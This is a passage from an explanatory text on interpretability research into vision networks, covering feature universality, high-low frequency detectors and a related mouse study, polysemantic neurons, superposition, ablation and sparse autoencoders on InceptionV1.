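Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard for universality. Researchers would first have to characterise several features and show that these features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. They would then have to find matching features in several layers of each network and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

Their example of the first difficulty is a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body. Suppose one network has the fur detector, another has the body detector, and we run the same 1,000 photographs through both. Both detectors fire on 100 photographs of furry dogs. The fur detector also fires on 10 photographs of fur coats, and the body detector on 10 photographs of porcelain dogs. If each detector is either on or off, the correlation between them is 0.90, although they detect different things. They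 differ on only 20 of the 1,000 photographs, so researchers need to find or make unusual images to tell them apart.

The evidence in 2020 was mainly pictures. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also found some low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained themselves. Cammarata and colleagues wrote in *Curve Detectors* that every vision model they explored in detail had neurons for curves, and that there had been hints of such neurons in published figures since 2013.

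Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet done much work comparing networks. Pictures of a curve detector from each of four networks show that all four have at least one, but not how many of a network's other neurons have no counterpart in the others.

### Matching neurons and weights

An earlier study had measured this. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet. The networks had the same layout and differed only in their random starting weights, and all four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of photographs correctly. For each neuron in one network, the researchers searched the same layer of another network for the neuron with the most similar activations. They measured similarity by the correlation

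$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-\mu_a)(b-\mu_b)\bigr]}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two neurons' activations at the same position in the same photograph, $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are their averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are their standard deviations. The table gives the share of neurons whose best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

| Layer | Neurons without a match above 0.5 |
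|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

Some neurons in every layer had nearly perfect counterparts, but only 8 per cent of those in the fourth layer had even a moderate match. The best-known examples of universal features come from early layers, where matches are most common, so they are probably not typical of the whole network.

However, a neuron without a match may still detect something that the other network represents. Suppose a neuron in the second network adds up four independent, equally variable neurons of the first, each with a weight of 0.5. Its correlation with each of them is 0.5, so it counts as unmatched, although the four together predict it perfectly. Li and colleagues tested for such cases by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero.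 A fairly good prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks cover similar sets of directions, but that the individual neurons often differ. One network might use six neurons for variations in faces where another uses five, so at least one neuron has no match. Families of rotated detectors could also fail to match. If one network's curve detectors fall halfway between the orientations of another's, no pair will match exactly even though both families detect curves. These results fit the universality claim better if features are directions than if each feature has to be a single neuron.

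Comparing activations can't settle the second requirement, because two networks could produce similar responses with different weights. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights directly. They used VGG-type networks trained on different collections of natural images, and separated the spatial patterns in the weights from the way the weights combine input channels. They then aligned the networks and compared the covariances of their weights, which show the directions along which a layer's weights vary most. In a range of layers, these directions appeared to be the same regardless of the training images.

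This is evidence that training on natural images leads to similar weights overall, but covariance doesn't show how individual neurons combine their inputs. For example, four neurons with two inputs each could have weights of (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while another four have weights of (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). Both sets have the same covariance, but each neuron in the first set combines both inputs, while each neuron in the second uses only one. Two networks could therefore match on this measure even if their circle detectors are built differently.

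The broadest recent comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), covers 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Because individual neurons have no standard correspondence across models, Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared how the models represent the same images. They gave every model 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similar the activations near the end of the network were for each pair of photographs. They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and one dimension might have high scores for all the animals.

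To measure how universal a dimension is, the researchers paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and averaged the agreement:

$$u(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\bigl(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $w_{m,k}$ is the list of scores for dimension $k$ of model $m$, $\pi(k)$ is its partner in model $m'$, and $M$ is the number of models. After a correction for chance agreement, the results ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the procedure on one model typically gave an agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension fell well short of a perfect match.

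Mahner and colleagues also asked people to look at the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension. People saw no common object or appearance in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. People can therefore understand most of the dimensions that recur. But the less universal dimensions contributed just as much to a model's table of similarities, so a catalogue of shared features would leave out a lot of what each model represents. A model's architecture, training data, training objective, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions were universal.

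This study doesn't solve the fur and dog-body problem, since two models could both group photographs of dogs together, one by fur and the other by body shape. It also didn't examine weights. The high-low frequency detector is still the best evidence that the same feature forms in several networks and that similar weights build it.

### A detector nobody expected

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a that respond to fine texture beside coarse texture. Together, these neurons cover all orientations of the boundary between the two textures.

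The researchers used much the same tests as for curve detectors. The optimised images always showed a contrast between fine and coarse patterns, even with the diversity term. The photographs that activated one neuron most strongly included the mesh of a microphone and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, each against a blurred background. But the neuron also responded to the brushed metal beside an MP3 player's shiny screen and to the text of a watermark, so it doesn't need a blurred background or even the edge of an object. The researchers also drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, and varied the direction and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of directions.

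Schubert and colleagues found that the network builds these detectors mainly from neurons in the layer below that respond to texture regardless of direction. All the detectors, whatever their direction, get their strongest inputs from the same fine-texture and coarse-texture groups in conv2d2. A detector's direction therefore comes mainly from where its weights are positive and negative. The network could instead have used neurons in the layer below that already compare fine with coarse texture in a particular direction.

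For example, a simplified detector could have weights of 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right for the fine group, and the opposite weights for the coarse group. Each group has an activation of 10 wherever its pattern appears and zero elsewhere.

| Left side | Right side | From the fine group | From the coarse group | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
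| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | −5 | −5 | −10 |

Without the negative weights, a uniform fine texture would still give 5, half as much as a real transition.

Schubert and colleagues checked whether the two groups detect fineness in general by summarising each as a weighted sum of neurons and testing it on images with one frequency at a time. One sum responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the orientation of the pattern had little effect on either. One exception to this simple account is neuron 181 in conv2d2, which already seems to compare two textures, but the one detector they describe appears to use it only as evidence of fine pattern.

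Of the twenty neurons in mixed3b with the strongest weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight are boundary detectors of some kind. Negative weights from these detectors are also useful when a later neuron responds to a shape that continues across some point, because a change of texture there is evidence against the shape.

Schubert and colleagues found single neurons of the same kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. When they factorised the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again got a fine component and a coarse component with nearly opposite weights. This comparison comes closest to meeting the second requirement because it covers how the detectors are built as well as what they respond to.

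This comparison is small, though. The researchers extracted only the two strongest components, and any neuron that prefers fine texture on one side is likely to have some positive weights from fine-texture neurons there. The weights are therefore similar partly because the features are similar. They could still have differed, since the other networks could have used earlier neurons that already compared the two textures. The narrow layer before these detectors in InceptionV1 might also make the two groups look cleaner, but the researchers found similar components in networks without such a layer.

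High-low frequency detectors are also a useful test of the method because nobody had predicted them. People who study vision expect to find curve detectors, so they might see curves in an ambiguous picture and stop looking for other explanations. Researchers might also have been able to understand only the few features that already made sense to them. The high-low frequency neurons confused them at first, and they had to work out from images and weights what the neurons detected and why that might be useful. Once they had named the feature, they could have started to see it too readily, but the drawn patterns provided a check that didn't depend on interpreting pictures.

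### Cells in cats, monkeys and mice

Some of InceptionV1's detectors resemble cells that neuroscientists had found decades earlier. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to light and dark stripes in a certain orientation, but only if the stripes are in the right place. Complex cells also respond to stripes in a certain orientation, but keep responding when the stripes shift. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that share an orientation and differ in position. InceptionV1 combines its Gabor filters in much the same way in conv2d1.

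This resemblance is not entirely independent evidence, because the visual cortex's hierarchy inspired the design of convolutional networks. The designers chose the layers and sliding kernels, but training produced the stripes and the weights that combine them.

Researchers usually compare curve detectors in networks with cells in V4, an area in the middle of the macaque's visual system. Pasupathy and Connor reported in 2001 that V4 cells are tuned to the shape of a boundary at a specific position, and Jiang, Li and Tang reported in 2019 that separate clusters of V4 cells encode orientation, curvature and corners. InceptionV1 also has neurons for lines, curves and corners. But a shared preference for curves meets only the first step of the standard that Olah and colleagues set for networks, and they mention the biological cells without comparing the two systems on the same images.

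According to "Zoom In", finding a feature in an artificial network first and then discovering it in animals would be much stronger evidence. The similarity could not then come from researchers looking only for known kinds of cell. Some neuroscientists had suggested that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

A study of mice later found something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a procedure closely related to feature visualisation:

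1. Show an awake mouse 5,100 photographs from ImageNet and record the activity of thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex.
2. Overnight, train a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. Use this network, a "digital twin" of the neurons, to optimise the most exciting image for a neuron. Then make 20 further images that differ as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85 per cent or more of the maximum.
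4. Show the images to the same mouse and record the same neurons.

Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.71, after adjusting for recording noise. When the researchers showed the varied images to mice, the neurons responded, on average, 75 per cent as strongly as they did to their most exciting image. This was somewhat below the predicted 85 per cent, but high enough to show that the images did not work only because of quirks in the digital twin.

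For many neurons, one part of the varied images always showed the same pattern, while the other showed a texture that could shift freely without much effect on the response. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building images from a fixed part and random pieces of a texture. In the mice, these images produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely of movable texture produced 31 per cent.

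In 76.5 per cent of the neurons, the movable part preferred finer detail than the fixed one, a difference like the one high-low frequency detectors respond to. The researchers also took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled each bird and its background with striped patterns. For 99.1 per cent of neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary between two patterns. The patterns differed only in frequency for 39.2 per cent of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single uniform pattern. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says that the classic cells respond to edges in brightness, while the two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or frequency, which can help separate an object from its background.

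This partly confirms the prediction. Both the mouse neurons and the artificial ones respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. The researchers did not build this feature into the search, which rewarded only strong responses and variety. But an InceptionV1 detector responds to many coarse patterns on its coarse side, while the mouse neurons need a specific pattern in the fixed part. Almost a quarter of the mouse neurons also didn't show the preference for finer detail in the movable part. The mouse feature is therefore better described as related to the one in InceptionV1 than as the same feature.

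The tests with striped birds used only the digital twin. The twin is a convolutional network, so it might exaggerate a preference that such networks tend to learn. This concern applies more to the boundary results than to the two-part structure, which experiments on the animals confirmed. The researchers have not tested whether the findings apply to other species, such as monkeys.

Ding and colleagues were more cautious in the published paper than in their April 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. In the preprint's abstract, they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract doesn't mention artificial networks' features, and in the discussion they say only that the two-part structure may be common to both kinds of system.

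In the mouse study, Ding and colleagues also took a first look at synapses, the biological counterpart of weights. They studied 706 connected pairs of neurons, using a dataset that combines recordings with a map of synapses. The receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation in the image than the sending one. The average increase was 0.16 on their index of variety, compared with 0.14 for pairs that lay close together but had no synapse. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that tolerant cells combine input from less tolerant ones, but the difference is small and all the connections came from only 19 sending neurons. The researchers could not yet examine several inputs to the same neuron, so nobody knows whether the two-part cells combine a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group as the detectors in InceptionV1 do.

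## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neuron 55 in mixed4e, or 4e:55, is polysemantic. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to Olah and colleagues, the optimised images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that all three share, such as two bright spots on a rounded surface.

Researchers had seen such neurons before. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes one in another network. Optimising an image to activate that neuron produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub whatever the starting point. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which introduced 4e:55, concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

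A neuron can respond to several things without being polysemantic. The dog-head neuron responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, but "a dog's head" describes both. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is considered polysemantic because nobody has found a similar description that covers both.

### One weight for 25 connections

If two neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can read these connections separately.

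Suppose one neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, and has a weight of 0.4 to a neuron that detects buses. The weight makes sense for car fronts, which look somewhat like bus fronts. But if a cat's face activates the first neuron to 5, it adds 2 to the bus neuron's pre-activation. The network can correct this with a weight of −0.4 from another neuron that responds only to cats. Someone reading the weights might conclude that cats count as evidence against buses, when the negative weight only cancels a side effect of the positive one.

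The problem gets worse along a chain of neurons. Three connected neurons with five meanings each give 125 combinations of meanings. Researchers can still describe each thing a neuron responds to and reason about its circuits to some extent, but Olah and colleagues hoped for a better solution. They suggested "unfolding" a network so that each polysemantic neuron becomes several neurons with one meaning each, or training networks that don't form polysemantic neurons.

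### Cars among the dog detectors

The car neuron in mixed4c seems to detect only cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network already had a neuron for cars before it mixed that feature with others, Olah and colleagues suspected that the mixing was useful, rather than a hard-to-avoid result of detecting cars and dogs by the same steps. They named it superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two rarely occur together.

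For example, suppose that spaniels excite neurons A and B, terriers excite B and C, and cars excite A and C, each with an activation of 1. A later neuron can detect cars with weights of 1 from A, −1 from B and 1 from C. Its input is then 1 + 1 = 2 for a car, 1 − 1 = 0 for a spaniel, and −1 + 1 = 0 for a terrier.

This arrangement doesn't save any neurons, because it uses three neurons for three features. Mixed neurons alone therefore don't prove superposition, which requires more features than neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that polysemantic neurons can also form by accident, or because the features are rotated relative to the neurons. The car circuit shows that the network mixes features, but it is still a hypothesis that it does so to save space.

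### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles. To store three features, a network can use directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \bigl(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\bigr), \qquad d_3 = \bigl(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\bigr)$$

The network adds the directions of the active features to get the two neurons' values, $h$. These values can be negative, so the two neurons in this example have no ReLU. The next layer then computes feature $i$ as $\max(0,\,d_i\cdot h)$, where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with each of the others it is −1/2.

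| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes back exactly, because ReLU removes the interference with the other two. Two active features each come back at half strength, and three cancel out. The method therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

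We can work out how rarely. Suppose each feature is independently active, with a value of 1, with probability $p$. Exactly two are active with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and their squared errors add up to 1/2. All three are active with probability $p^3$, and the errors add up to 3. The expected error is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = \tfrac32\,p^2(1+p)$$

The network could instead give two features a neuron each and always guess $p$ for the third. This gives an expected error of $p(1-p)$. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, superposition has an error of about 0.00015, against 0.0099 for separate neurons. If each is active half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, so separate neurons are better. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$.

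A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the favourable case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The number of possible combinations of active features is larger still. If at most three of 100 features are active at once, there are 166,751 combinations.

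### What small networks learn

The calculation shows that superposition can be worthwhile, but not that training will find it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to squeeze a list of features through fewer neurons and then recover it. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed

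$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $h$ is the compressed version and $x'$ is the attempt to recover $x$. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

With five features and two neurons, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more than two, because it could not remove the interference.

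In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which makes it more like a layer of InceptionV1, and gave the network ten features and five neurons. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active between about 20 and 50 per cent of the time, three neurons represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. At 5 to 8 per cent, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. A single network can therefore contain both pure and polysemantic neurons, which could explain why InceptionV1 has clean curve detectors as well as neurons like 4e:55.

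In the toy networks, features that never occurred together also tended to interfere with each other. This fits the idea that cars and dogs are good candidates for sharing neurons.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in trained networks, but they chose data that encouraged it. They could count the features because they knew which ones existed. Nobody has a complete list of the features in InceptionV1, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

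### Neurons compared with random directions

If a network spreads features over several neurons, single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had raised this doubt before InceptionV1 existed. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most, from a set that they had not used for training. They then did the same for random directions, by choosing the images that maximise

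$$\langle \phi(x),\, v\rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for image $x$ and $v$ is a random list of weights.

In a network for handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, while the images whose activations went furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

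They judged the images by eye, without scoring them, so they could have missed small differences. The test is also rather easy to pass. A trained network tends to give similar images similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction may resemble each other even if the network doesn't use that direction for anything.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images, called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels that belong to about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they:

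1. Found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the collection.
2. Enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the image and kept the regions above the threshold.
3. Compared these regions with the marked pixels for every concept.

The score for neuron $k$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

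where $M_k(x)$ is the neuron's region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the concept's. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This is a low bar. If both regions cover 100 pixels and share only 8, the score is 8/192, or 0.042. They report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They applied this to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They then rotated the layer at random, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all 256, and measured again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations caused smaller falls. Rotation loses no information, and the network would classify every image as before if the next layer reversed it. So neurons in this layer match human concepts for some reason other than helping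 the network classify. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

This is better evidence than the earlier comparison, and the two results are compatible. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. Anyone who picks a few good examples of each could easily miss this difference.

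However, neurons aren't necessarily the best unit just because they match concepts better than random directions do. A random direction mixes hundreds of neurons, while a useful direction might combine only three or four in the right proportions. Bau and colleagues expected some concepts to match combinations of neurons. They also kept only each neuron's highest-scoring concept, so their test doesn't show whether a neuron responds to other things too. Neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, could count as a cat detector.

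### Deleting single neurons

A neuron that matches a concept may still be unimportant to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by setting one neuron's activation to zero at a time and measuring the damage. They also gave each neuron a score for class selectivity:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

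$\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on huskies and 2 on everything else scores 0.5.

Selective neurons were no more important than the rest. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers. Deleting selective neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also did no extra damage. Morcos and colleagues warned that researchers who study highly selective neurons, or optimise images for single neurons, may be misled.

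That warning applies less to curve detectors than it seems. Curves occur in photographs of clocks, cups and cars, so a perfect curve detector would have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't measure selectivity for features and don't know whether their result extends to it.

Overall accuracy can also hide a large effect on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. A loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. Deleting a neuron for waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent.

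For more than half the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10 per cent. Picking the worst of 365 classes makes a large drop more likely, but chance wouldn't explain why the damaged classes match what the neurons respond to. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important neurons for a class, its accuracy fell by 28 per cent on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. A neuron's class selectivity predicted the largest drop its removal caused in any single class, but not the drop in overall accuracy.

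These experiments show that understandable neurons can matter, but not that each one responds to only one thing, because deleting a neuron removes all of its functions. If the dog neurons after mixed4c also carry the car feature, deleting them should make the network worse at recognizing both dogs and cars. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that deletion can show whether a trained network relies on selective neurons, but not whether it needed to learn them.

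### Looking for better directions in InceptionV1

Random directions are a poor alternative to neurons, so researchers needed a way to search for good ones. In 2024, Gorton returned to the first five layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders. Such a network rewrites the activations $x$ at one position in the image as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder has more directions than the layer has neurons, eight times as many in mixed3b. Training rewards it for reproducing $x$ accurately and penalises the sum of the feature activations, so it learns to use few features at a time.

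The three directions from the earlier example show why the penalty is necessary. Because they add up to zero, the values (1, 0) can be written exactly as either $d_1$ or $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. The feature activations add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which uses one feature instead of three.

Gorton checked the resulting features using optimised images and photographs at many levels of activation. One feature in conv2d1 responds to gradual changes in brightness. The earlier researchers could not categorise neuron 44, the one most involved in this feature. The autoencoder divided the neuron among features for brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector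 and one for boundaries with fur.

For curves, Gorton repeated the drawn-shape tests that researchers had used on the original family of curve detectors. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves in several of the orientations that no single neuron in the family covered.

Neuron 3b:359 was a natural place to look for the missing curves because it responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split this "double curve" neuron mainly into three features. Two detect single curves, and the third still detects both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and the highest activations of the two single-curve features rose.

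This supports her explanation. If an autoencoder describes one curve partly with a single-curve feature and partly with the double-curve feature, a stronger penalty pushes it toward using only the single-curve feature. But a strong penalty can also suppress real features, and the comparison covers only one neuron and three autoencoders. The evidence would be more convincing if the double-curve feature disappeared entirely while the autoencoder still reproduced the activations well.

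The results support much of the original account of curve detectors, since an autoencoder, which doesn't treat single neurons as the unit, found many of the same detectors. This evidence isn't completely independent, because the autoencoder is trained to find directions that are seldom active, and the curve neurons are seldom active too. The results also change the account, because the family covers more orientations than was apparent from its neurons, and what looked like a detector for two curves is probably two detectors that share a neuron.

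Gorton presents these findings as examples of what she thinks is a general trend, but she doesn't try to establish the trend systematically, so we can't tell from them what share of polysemantic neurons would split cleanly. To find out, researchers could draw neurons and features at random, have people judge them without knowing which is which, and report the failures as well as the successes.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes two attempts by other researchers to split neurons in vision networks by changing the network's parts. PURE finds the separate circuits that make a neuron respond to each concept, and treats the neuron as several virtual ones. Hesse and colleagues rewire a trained network, without retraining it, to give the concepts separate channels. This is close to the unfolding that Olah and colleagues had hoped for.

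### Features spread across branches

To save computation, Gorton trained the autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one of each layer's parallel branches. She assumed that a feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable kernel size. Researchers had already found that the curve detectors in mixed3b were concentrated in the five-by-five branch, an example of branch specialisation.

She later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and corrected this assumption. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on neurons in the five-by-five branch. Some features had almost none there, and many seemed spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the earlier finding. Gorton says the features from the first experiments are still valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch misses any feature that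 can be found only by combining branches.

The correction also affects how researchers read the weights. If a curve feature has 80 per cent of its weight in one branch and 20 per cent in others, the diagram for the five-by-five neurons leaves out some of the connections that form it. The missing connections may be small, but a reader of the original circuit would have no reason to look for them.

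*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to all the neurons in each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders keep the 32 most active features at each position and set the rest to zero, so they don't need a sparsity penalty. In mixed4a, the five-by-five branch seemed to specialise in complex shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, it had many features for animals in a particular pose or part of the image, and in mixed4d and mixed4e it had features for particular kinds of animal. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on the one-by-one branch.

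These are again tendencies. The animal-part features in mixed4d had about 40 to 60 per cent of their weight on the five-by-five branch, which is a large share for a small branch, and the rest elsewhere. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both contribute to an animal-face feature in mixed4c. It resembles the union over cases in the dog-head circuit, but with features instead of neurons. The study gives examples from each layer rather than a full catalogue.

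Sparse autoencoders still assume that a feature is a direction, and some researchers doubt that directions are the right unit either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off without changing the activations' direction. Suppose a later neuron has a weight of 1 from a curve feature and a bias of −3. A curve activation of 2 gives an output of 0, but an activation of 6 gives an output of 3, so the feature's direction alone isn't enough to predict the neuron's output.

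## From a few neurons to a whole network: coverage, cost and automation

InceptionV1 contains thousands of neurons or directions to study, and the best-known circuits involve only a small fraction of them. Distill introduced the Circuits thread as an attempt to go through the whole model and understand each neuron and its connections.

### How much of InceptionV1 the researchers covered

The first five layers contain 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network by Distill's round figure of 10,000. Olah wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. He and his colleagues sorted all 1,056 into families, such as Gabor filters, curve detectors and boundary detectors, but studied very few of them closely:

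| What the researchers did | Neurons | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted them into families | 1,056 | 10.6% |
| Tested the main curve and high-low frequency families with drawn patterns | 25 | 0.25% |
| Labelled photographs by hand across a neuron's range of activations | 1 | 0.01% |

The researchers suspected that some families were natural groups of features, but left the question open. They called many others categories of convenience, or had little confidence in them. They still thought the sorting was worthwhile, because biologists had classified species long before they had a theory of evolution to explain the groups.

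Studying the ten curve detectors took months instead of the planned week. If it took three months, the first five layers would take about 26 years at the same rate, and the whole network 250. These estimates are too high, because the researchers spent part of those months inventing techniques they could reuse on other neurons. But even at ten times the speed, the whole network would take 25 years.

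The researchers answered that such close study is usually unnecessary, because a family's main function is visible at a glance. They used a website, OpenAI Microscope, that takes seconds to show a neuron's optimised image and the photographs that excite it. The researchers say they understood the basics of the curve detectors when they first saw them, and months of tests largely confirmed that impression.

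Curve detectors are a favourable case, though. At first glance, the fur detector in mixed4a looked like a dog-head detector, and the detector for cups and pans looked like a curve detector. The researchers also found many neurons in mixed3b hard to describe at all. To find out how often first impressions are right, they could have written down a guess for each neuron in a random sample and tested every guess as thoroughly as they tested 3b:379.

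Splitting neurons into cleaner features leaves more features to classify. Bozoukov trained autoencoders with 16 directions for every neuron, which gives 8,192 directions for mixed4a and 13,312 for mixed4e, although some may never be active. Bozoukov didn't try to classify them all, and suggested using automated methods to understand the whole network.

### What a complete account would need

Even a correct label for every neuron wouldn't explain why the network classifies a photograph as a Siberian husky rather than an Eskimo dog. If the husky score is 12 and the Eskimo dog score is 11, the difference might come from one neuron for blue eyes or from hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little. Researchers can use the labels to identify features that could matter, but they also need the weights and activations to work out how much each one contributed.

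The replacement test described for the curve detectors could measure how complete an explanation of any part of the network is. If $A$ is the network's accuracy with the original part, with a substitute written from the explanation, or with the part deleted, the share of the part's useful function that the explanation recovers is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{replaced}} - A_{\text{deleted}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{deleted}}}$$

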